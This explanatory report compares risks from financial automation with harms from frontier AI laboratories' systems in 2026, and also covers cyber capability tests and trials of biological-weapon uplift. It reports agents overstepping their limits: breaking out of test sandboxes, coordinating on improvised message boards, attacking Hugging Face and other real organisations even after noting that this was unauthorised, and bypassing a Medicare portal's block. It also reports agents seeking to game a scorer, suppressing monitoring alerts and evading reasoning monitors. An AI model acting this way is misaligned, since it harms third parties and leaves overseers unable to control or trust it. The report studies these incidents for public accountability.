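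AI agents might make such episodes more common if many of them run on the same few models. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised this possibility in a speech in June. She explained in *Agents of change* (2026) that agents that respond alike to the same prompts or triggers could amplify price swings when markets are under stress. Their goals might also drift from those their owners set. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Until they have results, we can't tell how much worse AI agents would be than the hedge funds of 2026, or whether a mix of different agents might steady a market.

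### Traders that learn to collude

Programs that learn from experience can also learn to collude without being told to. The best-known demonstration involves shop prices rather than share trading. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello put two pricing programs into a simulated market. In each round, both programs chose one of 15 prices, based only on what each had charged in the round before. They could not send each other messages and were not instructed to cooperate. Each began by trying prices more or less at random, recorded how profitable each choice was, and gradually came to favour the most profitable.

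The programs charged well above the competitive price. The economists measured profits on a scale from 0 per cent, the level under full competition, to 100 per cent, the level a monopolist would earn. Average profits were between about 70 and 90 per cent, depending on how the programs learned. When the economists forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both raised their prices again over the next few rounds. This punishment makes the result look like collusion rather than a failure to learn to compete. In the economists' main set-up, adding a third and a fourth seller reduced the extra profit but did not eliminate it.

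The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle in a market that hardly changed, while traders on a real stock exchange face many competitors and constant news. If trading programs did learn to collude, perhaps by all leaving a wide gap between the prices at which they buy and sell, investors would pay more for every trade. Competition lawyers would find this hard to deal with because they usually look for evidence of an agreement. The collusion would be a steady cost to savers, but it would not by itself make a bank fail.

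### Agents and bank runs

Banks are more exposed to a sudden loss of cash. A bank lends most of its deposits out for years but promises to repay depositors whenever they ask. A bank with £100 billion of deposits might be able to raise £35 billion in a day, from its own cash and by borrowing against its assets. If worried customers withdraw £5 billion a day, the bank has a week to reassure them or find more money. But if they try to withdraw £40 billion in one morning, it runs out of cash that morning, even if its loans are sound.

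Phones and online banking have already made bank runs much faster. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion the next day, but regulators closed it first. Those customers still had to hear the rumours and decide to act. An AI agent instructed to keep a company's money in the safest account could monitor the news constantly and move the money within seconds. Thousands of agents built on the same model might all move money in response to the same false report.

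Such a run would require customers to let agents move their money. Breeden observed in June that consumers and merchants had so far mostly used agents for recommendations, and that people still made the payments themselves. Technology companies and payment firms are working to automate payment too. Deposit insurance would also slow a run, since customers whose money is fully insured have less to fear from a bank failure. It would do less to stop large companies from withdrawing their deposits, which are often well above the insured limit.

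### What limits the damage

Trading halts address the speed of automated trading. After the flash crash, the SEC and the exchanges introduced *circuit breakers* for individual shares, at first as a trial. These stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10 per cent in the previous five. The existing market-wide circuit breakers had not triggered that day because the index had not fallen far enough. Halts work best when everyone stops and restarts together. The worst share prices that afternoon appeared after firms had paused separately, so Kirilenko and colleagues recommended short market-wide pauses with an organised reopening.

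Breeden has suggested that markets may need a stronger safeguard for AI, such as a kill switch that limits or stops trading everywhere if faulty models cause a collapse. Regulators would have to decide very quickly whether the models were faulty or had reacted to bad news before people did.

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders, so it can absorb losses before depositors or lenders suffer. The Bank of England's committee also requires banks to hold an extra layer of capital, currently 2 per cent of their risk-adjusted UK exposures, which it can release in bad times. In March it judged that British banks could keep lending even if conditions became much worse than expected. Hedge funds and trading firms do not hold capital under the same rules, and banks lend them a great deal, so a trading failure could spread to the banks through those loans.

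A bank that is short of cash but has good loans can borrow against them from the central bank to pay its depositors. This takes time, because the central bank has to check the assets first. After the runs of March 2023, British regulators proposed in March 2026 that banks prepare better, including by placing assets with the Bank of England in advance. That would help a bank cope with agents that move deposits quickly, as long as it had placed enough assets.

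These protections do little for a bank whose computers have stopped working. It may have plenty of capital and still be unable to make a payment or tell customers what they own. Breeden asked whether important firms should have completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild their main ones from nothing. She also raised the idea of one bank taking over another's basic services in an emergency, as Ukrainian banks have planned to do since 2022. These proposals are much less developed than the rules on capital.

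### How central banks judged the danger in 2026

In March the Bank of England's committee found little evidence that financial firms had adopted advanced AI in a way that would threaten the whole system. Firms were hardly using it for central decisions, such as whom to lend to, whom to insure or what to trade. An important reason was that they could not explain or predict its behaviour well enough, and thought the risks outweighed the gains. The committee expected the danger to increase, perhaps quickly, because more firms intended to use advanced AI. It also said a firm might gain from using AI agents while harming others, for example through more payment fraud or sharper market movements. It asked regulators to examine the use of agents in payments and trading more closely.

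Other officials described a similar situation. Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, cited a survey in which 5 per cent of asset managers gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority. That figure is a share of managers, not of the money they manage, so a few very large funds could matter more than hundreds of small ones.

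The Bank was already more worried about what outsiders might do with frontier models. In May, it published *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* with the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave. They told firms to prepare for faster and more disruptive cyber attacks, and to find and repair weaknesses in their software more quickly. In June, Breeden called the cyber abilities of AI agents her "most proximate" concern for financial stability. She then described trading agents as something that "could change quickly".

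The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) took the same view. The committee judged that rapid progress in frontier AI had significantly increased the risks from cyber attacks and operational failures. Attackers could use the models to find and exploit flaws, and banks would have to change their software more often to keep up. Those changes can themselves cause outages, and Breeden gave the CrowdStrike update as an example. The committee thought it unclear whether better AI would help attackers more than defenders, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026).

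The committee also warned that a crisis could start in a more familiar way. Investors, including hedge funds, had borrowed heavily to buy shares, and AI companies were borrowing more to pay for data centres. If people lost faith in the profits they expected from AI, share prices could fall sharply and some of those companies might struggle to repay their debts, even if no automated system malfunctioned. Such a crash could do enormous damage and would involve the laboratories as businesses, but it would not show whether their models were dangerous.

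At the end of August the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, told the G20 group of large economies that the risks of frontier AI would cross national borders, as Fitzgerald reported in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (2026). By the end of September the committee had new cases to consider, in which laboratories' agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns* reports the committee's view that these incidents strengthened the case for firms to prepare. The Bank had until then warned mostly about criminals and hostile states using the models, but the new cases suggested that a model might cause trouble without anyone telling it to attack.

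In November the Bank announced that its 2027 test of operational resilience will include threats from advanced AI, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank is also preparing an exercise in which financial authorities practise responding to several cyber incidents at once. Ordinary stress tests check whether banks have enough capital to survive a recession, whereas these exercises are more about whether banks can keep services running and who coordinates the response if they can't.

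By late 2026 the Bank of England appeared more worried about attackers using frontier models than about the AI that financial firms were using themselves. This was partly because those firms had given advanced AI little control over anything important, and the ranking could change if they let it run trading or payments. The ranking also rests on attacks that might happen, whereas the flash crash and the Knight Capital failure have already occurred. The two dangers are hard to separate, because a frontier model might find the flaw, but the damage would spread through the payment systems, old servers and hurried software updates that banks already depend on.

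## What harm have the laboratories' own systems done so far?

In 2026, agents from several frontier laboratories broke into other organisations' computers and took data and passwords, though nobody had told them to attack those organisations. Nobody appears to have died as a result, and no loss close to Knight Capital's is publicly known. Chatbots in everyday use may have done more serious harm. Families and governments have gone to court over suicides and killings that they link to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot.

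### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of practice software and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a program can reach. It left off many of the safeguards it puts on its products because it wanted to see what the models could do.

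According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may have no solution. Agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone and offline, but many found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on an improvised message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models independently, and Greenblatt is from the research group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

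About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. They had already worked out how to produce the flags by cheating, but they expected the automatic scorer to disqualify any flag found that way. They were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs, stored at Hugging Face, that might show how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how a flag was found, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

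The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They obtained a limited amount of private data and the credentials for the company's messaging system, and some copied private test data into a public dataset. They also broke into OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

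People had asked the agents to hack practice software, but not to attack Hugging Face. Some agents acknowledged the difference in their written reasoning. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another stopped over the same concern, then resumed when another agent posted a go-ahead that it had no authority to give. A few refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues looked at the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined in.

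OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. One of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand how serious this was. The company also had not run its software for monitoring models' written reasoning on these tests. It estimates that the software's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

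The independent investigation supports the account of how the agents behaved, although the investigators had to rely heavily on AI tools, which they described as often unreliable, to search more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's safeguards, so what we know about the damage comes mainly from OpenAI and Hugging Face.

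### The organisations that Anthropic's models breached

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cyber test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which they had to break into another machine on a fictional network. Their instructions said that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access. But Anthropic and its testing contractor, Irregular, had misunderstood each other and left the machines online, so Claude did not have to break out of the test environment to reach the internet.

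Three different models were involved, and they behaved differently when signs appeared that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Over four runs it took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. In every run its reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, but it did not stop.
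- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public website, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its network. Early on, its reasoning had noted that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation.
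- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

In July, Anthropic thought the cause was closer to a failure in running the tests than to misalignment in the models. But a month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it blamed both its operational security and two alignment problems. In a further assessment, it called the alignment problems "biased reasoning", a tendency to dismiss evidence that the internet was real, and "recklessness", a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

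In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had got into outside systems in January. The company's first review had missed a set of test sessions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. Anthropic has since hired METR to investigate all four incidents. METR has wider access than it had at OpenAI, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

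### Cases where the agents were meant to be online

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its cyber tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so accidental access does not explain every case. OpenAI has also written about the institute's tests, and about another incident at Irregular much like Anthropic's. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (Willison, 2026) reports that in this incident one of OpenAI's models attacked a real website that happened to share its name with a fictional target.

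Unlike those models, the OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government website was not supposed to be hacking anything. On 18 June, it was researching public spending on medicines and visited a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent got round the block. It obtained aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, but OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called this "obviously unacceptable", while his deputy, Richard Marles, described the impact as "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

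From mid-May, OpenAI's agents also took over a German wiki for software developers. They were doing timed research exercises on the web, and OpenAI had meant them only to read websites. Without being asked, they used the wiki to swap answers and share ways around their restrictions. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The harm was closer to vandalism than to a serious breach.

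OpenAI knew about the wiki for weeks before outside researchers published their findings in September. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that the company said it had not disclosed the episode because it was similar to ones it had already shared. OpenAI then promised to set rules for disclosing such incidents.

### How the incidents came to light

Hugging Face detected its intruders within days. Other organisations learned of theirs from the laboratory responsible, often months later:

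| Systems affected | Break-in | When the owner knew | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July | Hugging Face |
| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | September | OpenAI |
| Three organisations breached by Claude | From April | 27 July at the earliest | Anthropic |
| Systems in Anthropic's fourth incident | January | By 9 September | Anthropic |

Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack. In the Anthropic cases, neither of the two organisations the company managed to reach in July had noticed anything. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company should have reported the Medicare breach much sooner. He also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not emailed about it, according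 to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

Much of the record therefore depends on laboratories searching their own logs and reporting what they find. By the time of Kwon's evidence, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. It had also told California's attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly, according to WGCU's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these self-reported cases were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

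Other laboratories have had similar trouble. Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real companies during a cyber test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian report. Anthropic's January incident was earlier, although the report calls Gemini's the first known case of its kind. WGCU reports that Meta has said its systems hacked into places they shouldn't have.

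There have probably been more incidents than are known. The unknown ones are unlikely to include the shutdown of a hospital or power station, because people would have noticed. Stolen data is much easier to miss, and a password stolen in a test could lead to harm later if it reached a criminal.

### Harm to chatbot users

Laboratories' products reach far more people than their test agents do. *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (The San Francisco Standard, 2025) describes two cases that the attorneys general of California and Delaware raised in a letter to OpenAI in September 2025. In one, the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued the company, alleging that he had killed himself after encouragement from ChatGPT. In the other, a man in Connecticut killed his mother and himself after the chatbot allegedly deepened his psychosis by agreeing with his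 delusions about her.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, alleging negligence and misleading the public, among other things, according to PPC Land (2026). By November at least eight states were suing. They allege that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving the model.

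British Columbia has sued over a mass shooting at a school, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The complaint is about how the company's staff handled a warning, so even if the court agreed, it would be a weak example of harm by the model itself.

In the other cases, it is hard to tell whether the chatbot changed what happened. People who are already in danger may turn to a chatbot because they have nobody else to talk to, so a death that follows a conversation may have had other causes. Saved conversations help because a court can read exactly what the chatbot wrote, but they can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

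OpenAI's figures give some idea of how many people are at risk. In October 2025, the company estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Among a billion weekly users, those rates would amount to 1.5 million and 700,000 people.

Because these systems have so many users, faults too rare to show up in testing can still hurt a lot of people. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in one out of every 1,000 conversations with someone who is suicidal. Testers who tried 300 such conversations would have about a 74 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. But if each of the 1.5 million people had one conversation a week, about 1,500 would get a dangerous reply each week. A change to the model can also reach all its users at once, as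 CrowdStrike's faulty file did.

The one-in-1,000 rate is invented, and OpenAI's figures count people in distress, not people the chatbot harmed. The conversation may have left some of them better off, particularly if it persuaded them to call for help. Nobody has good figures for the balance of help and harm, so the toll could be anywhere from a few deaths to a large number that no accident inquiry would count.

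### What governments have done

Fortune (2026) reported in September that no US law required OpenAI to disclose incidents like the one at the German wiki. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that could pose risks across society to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent a report about the wiki but would not say when. Australia is considering mandatory reporting too, which OpenAI said it would welcome. Major AI companies have signed a non-binding agreement with the White House to develop AI responsibly.

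A coalition of American attorneys general demanded more information from OpenAI about the July attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then sued the company on 16 November under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance (conduct that affects a whole community). He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He considers the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

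Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. He also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. An order to change how it trains and tests models could cost it far more. OpenAI says the state has singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found. The case was still at the allegation stage in November.

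### A new kind of fault, or badly run tests?

The break-ins have done much less damage than the worst failures of ordinary automation. The two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, and Knight Capital lost more than $460 million. One of the larger known costs of the OpenAI incidents is the search for more of them. The company was spending over $500,000 a day on it, and a hundred days at that rate would cost about a ninth of Knight's loss. The deaths that plaintiffs link to ChatGPT make the laboratories' record considerably worse, but there appear to be far fewer than 346 known cases.

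People with simple weapons can also do more damage than these agents have. Shortly before the wiki story broke, saboteurs attacked a substation near Cologne and knocked out generating units with a combined capacity of 4,200 megawatts. Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) uses the comparison to argue for some humility in judging the agents' impact. The comparison helps show how minor the agents' damage has been, but it doesn't help determine which group of systems is more dangerous, because the saboteurs were not an automated system.

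Those who worry most about the laboratories think the damage so far is the wrong thing to measure. MCAS and Power Peg followed their programmed rules in situations where those rules did harm. Some of OpenAI's agents, by contrast, wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unauthorised and then joined it. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the limits of the agents' environment had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack. The training had rewarded some of the probing. The company has also seen models find more complex ways to cheat as they become more capable, so the same fault could do more harm in a better model.

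One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

The opposing argument is that the tests were badly run. OpenAI gave its agents tasks that may have been impossible, removed the usual safeguards and left its monitoring software off. When it later tested a model with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by as much as 100-fold or more. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. Its newest model was the only one of the three to stop by itself, which might mean that this behaviour improves as models advance, but Anthropic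 admits that three incidents with different tasks are too few to establish that.

Poor testing explains much of how the agents reached real systems and why nobody stopped them sooner, but not why some carried on after recognising that they had no permission. It is also a poor explanation for the Medicare breach, since that agent had only been asked to find some statistics. More monitoring should help but may not be enough. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press's account of California's case.

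A badly run test still counts as a danger from a laboratory when comparing laboratories with other deployed systems. Whether the test or the model was at fault matters more for predicting future harm. A laboratory can fix a test environment without changing the model, but a tendency to ignore limits would affect every product that uses the model. Normal safeguards might make a break-in 100 times less likely per task. If customers gave agents 1,000 times as many tasks as the laboratories' tests did, there would still be ten times as many break-ins.

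## Does greater capability make the laboratories' systems the worse threat?

Greater capability has made the laboratories' systems more dangerous as tools for cyber attacks. In 2026 the best models could take over a small, poorly defended computer network without human help. The evidence that greater capability has increased the danger from biological weapons is weaker, because apparently nobody has published a trial of whether the models of 2026 can help a beginner with the laboratory work.

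### The argument from capability

People who think the laboratories are the greater threat don't need a long list of past disasters. Their argument has three steps:

1. Some harms require skills that few people have, such as finding unknown flaws in well-protected software. Among automated systems, only the newest models have those skills.
2. The skills are general and cheap to copy. A model that finds flaws for a company that wants to repair them can also find flaws for a thief. Training another human expert takes years, but running another copy of a model takes only computing power.
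3. The largest possible loss therefore rises with each more capable model, whatever damage earlier models did.

The chatbots of 2023 could not take over a company's network, so we can learn little from their record about models that can. Ordinary automation doesn't gain new skills in this way. Giving a trading program like Knight Capital's more money to trade only increases how much it can lose.

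The argument works only where a lack of skill holds attackers back. If they mainly lack materials, money or a motive, a more capable system makes little difference. The argument is also about the largest possible loss, but expected harm depends on how likely a loss is as well as its size.

Cyber attacks and biological weapons test the argument well because they differ in what an attacker needs besides a capable model. A cyber attack takes place on computers, where a model can do the work itself, but to make a biological weapon, somebody has to grow and handle a living organism or a virus.

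### Attacks on computer networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and the institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. Each model tested starts with access to the network and instructions to attack it. Three models, including the two that did best, each had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The others had fewer attempts of that length, or none.

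AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model, announced in April, was the first to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Two years earlier, the best models could barely manage beginners' hacking tasks.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulation that includes industrial control equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck among the ordinary computers, so its failure showed little about how well it could attack industrial equipment.

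In a long attack, a small improvement in skill can greatly increase the chance of success. If a model has to complete 32 steps in a row without retries, and has a 90 per cent chance of completing each one, it will succeed in about 3 per cent of its attempts. At 97 per cent per step, it will succeed in about 38 per cent. Real attackers can often retry, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how a model that almost always fails can have a successor that often succeeds.

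The simulation has no security staff trying to stop the attack and lacks many defensive tools that are common in real companies. The model is also not penalised for setting off alerts, whereas in a well-run company somebody might notice the intruder after a few steps and disconnect it. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against strong defences.

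AISI also estimates the length of hacking task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measuring length by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Both succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, so the test can no longer measure them well. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI relied partly on experts' guesses about how long tasks take.

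OpenAI tested a later model, GPT-6 Astra, on harder targets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company classified the model as "Critical" for cybersecurity on 1 September, the first time it had used that level for any model. Its rules set two conditions, and a model has to meet only one:

- The model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and write working attacks on them, without human help.
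- The model can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the user's computer when the browser opened a file. It also found a way to turn an ordinary user's account on a well-protected operating system into full control of the machine. OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed browser flaws, because Astra might have seen the answers to an older test during training. While working on the new test, Astra also found and used two undisclosed flaws.

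This is strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit flaws, although OpenAI evaluated its own model. It is weaker evidence about attacks on whole organisations, where an intruder also has to evade defenders.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release two days after the designation. OpenAI at first allowed only a small group of testers to use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. In tests of tricks meant to obtain forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. If an attacker tried eight different tricks on Astra, each with an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is about 51 per cent. A real attacker would probably do worse, because OpenAI also uses separate software to detect abuse and applies stricter limits to suspicious accounts.

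A more capable model does not necessarily behave worse. OpenAI designed a test to resemble the conditions in which its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Without its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs, while the more capable Astra never did. But Astra was also better at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning, and it sometimes evaded monitoring when testers told it to. Good behaviour in a test may therefore be harder to confirm in a more capable model.

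### Help with biological weapons

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and admitted "some uncertainty". It reached the same verdict three weeks later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

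Anthropic sets these thresholds and can change them. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for new weapons among the changes to the company's safety policy, so verdicts from before and after the change may not be comparable.

OpenAI has also tested whether its model could help create new biological threats. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's account of the test, which involved two leading experts in pandemic science. The experts used a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its usual restrictions and asked short, open questions, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might. They found that the model struggled to combine known biological ideas into new threats. A specialist who asked more precise questions might have got further.

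These verdicts are experts' judgments of what a model might make possible. To measure how much a model helps, researchers have to compare people working in a laboratory with and without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

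The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks resembled stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers used a stand-in that is not a weapon. The researchers mainly wanted to know how many people would complete the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily explain the difference, but so few people succeeded that the trial could also have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that 40.4 per cent would succeed with models and 18.8 per cent without. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

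Other results suggest that the models helped a little. About 69 per cent of the people with models succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. They warned against treating this as the worst that frontier models could do.

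One explanation for the poor results is that biology depends on practical skill that people can't learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, which fits this explanation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) identifies another cause from the participants' conversations and notebooks, which show that the models often gave wrong advice.

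A reanalysis of the DNA task shows how much bad advice from the models may have mattered. The original study counted 56 people in the group with models as requesting the right materials, but many of them also ordered the wrong pieces of DNA and later used those. In their final attempts, only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for people with a sound plan could therefore be as high as 41 per cent. Those without one might have failed at the practical work even with good advice, so we can't tell how many failed because of the models.

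Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A new trial could well find a larger benefit, but researchers can't tell how large by re-reading the old conversations.

Computer-based tests already show larger gains. One asks 322 difficult questions about solving problems in virology. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that experts averaged 22 per cent on the portions they took, while novices using models scored 28 per cent. The latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent on their own, so the novices were getting only part of the help available. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study in which models made novices 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks. The review concludes that models may help much more with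 digital analysis than with physical work.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial in November in which beginners planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus using either an early version of the company's Beam model or a rival model, Kimi K3. Nobody did any laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model gave material help. But it also acknowledged that the sample was small, that one unusual result had affected the findings and that they were not statistically significant, so "no material help" is too strong a conclusion. The company has started laboratory trials for more capable models.

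Trained scientists may be a greater concern than beginners. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic found five cases of activity that could have supported the development of biological weapons. The company banned the users, who were working scientists, though it could not say that they meant harm. A trial of novices can't show how much a model would help trained scientists, who already have the practical skill that the novices lacked.

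### How capability leaves the laboratories

A laboratory that keeps a model on its own computers can refuse requests, look for abuse and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model gives up most of that control, because anyone can download the model's parameters, run it privately and train it to stop refusing. Open-weight models generally trail the best closed ones by months, though the gap depends on the task.

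If the gap is eight months and AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months per doubling still holds, open-weight models could complete hacking tasks a little under a third as long as the best closed models could. They would reach the closed models' present level in eight months. A laboratory's restrictions therefore give everyone else some time to prepare, but eight months is short for a hospital or water company that has to replace old equipment.

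Criminals are already using AI agents that no laboratory controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that the FBI issued a warning on 13 November about ARTEX, an open-source platform for testing computer security. Someone using the name Autumn-27 released it in July. ARTEX has no model of its own, so each user connects it to one. Its agents then search a target for weaknesses and try to exploit them. In the warning, quoted in L.A. Times' *‘It’s not fine’*, the FBI described attacks on organisations around the world since at least August and blamed both criminals and hackers aligned with governments.

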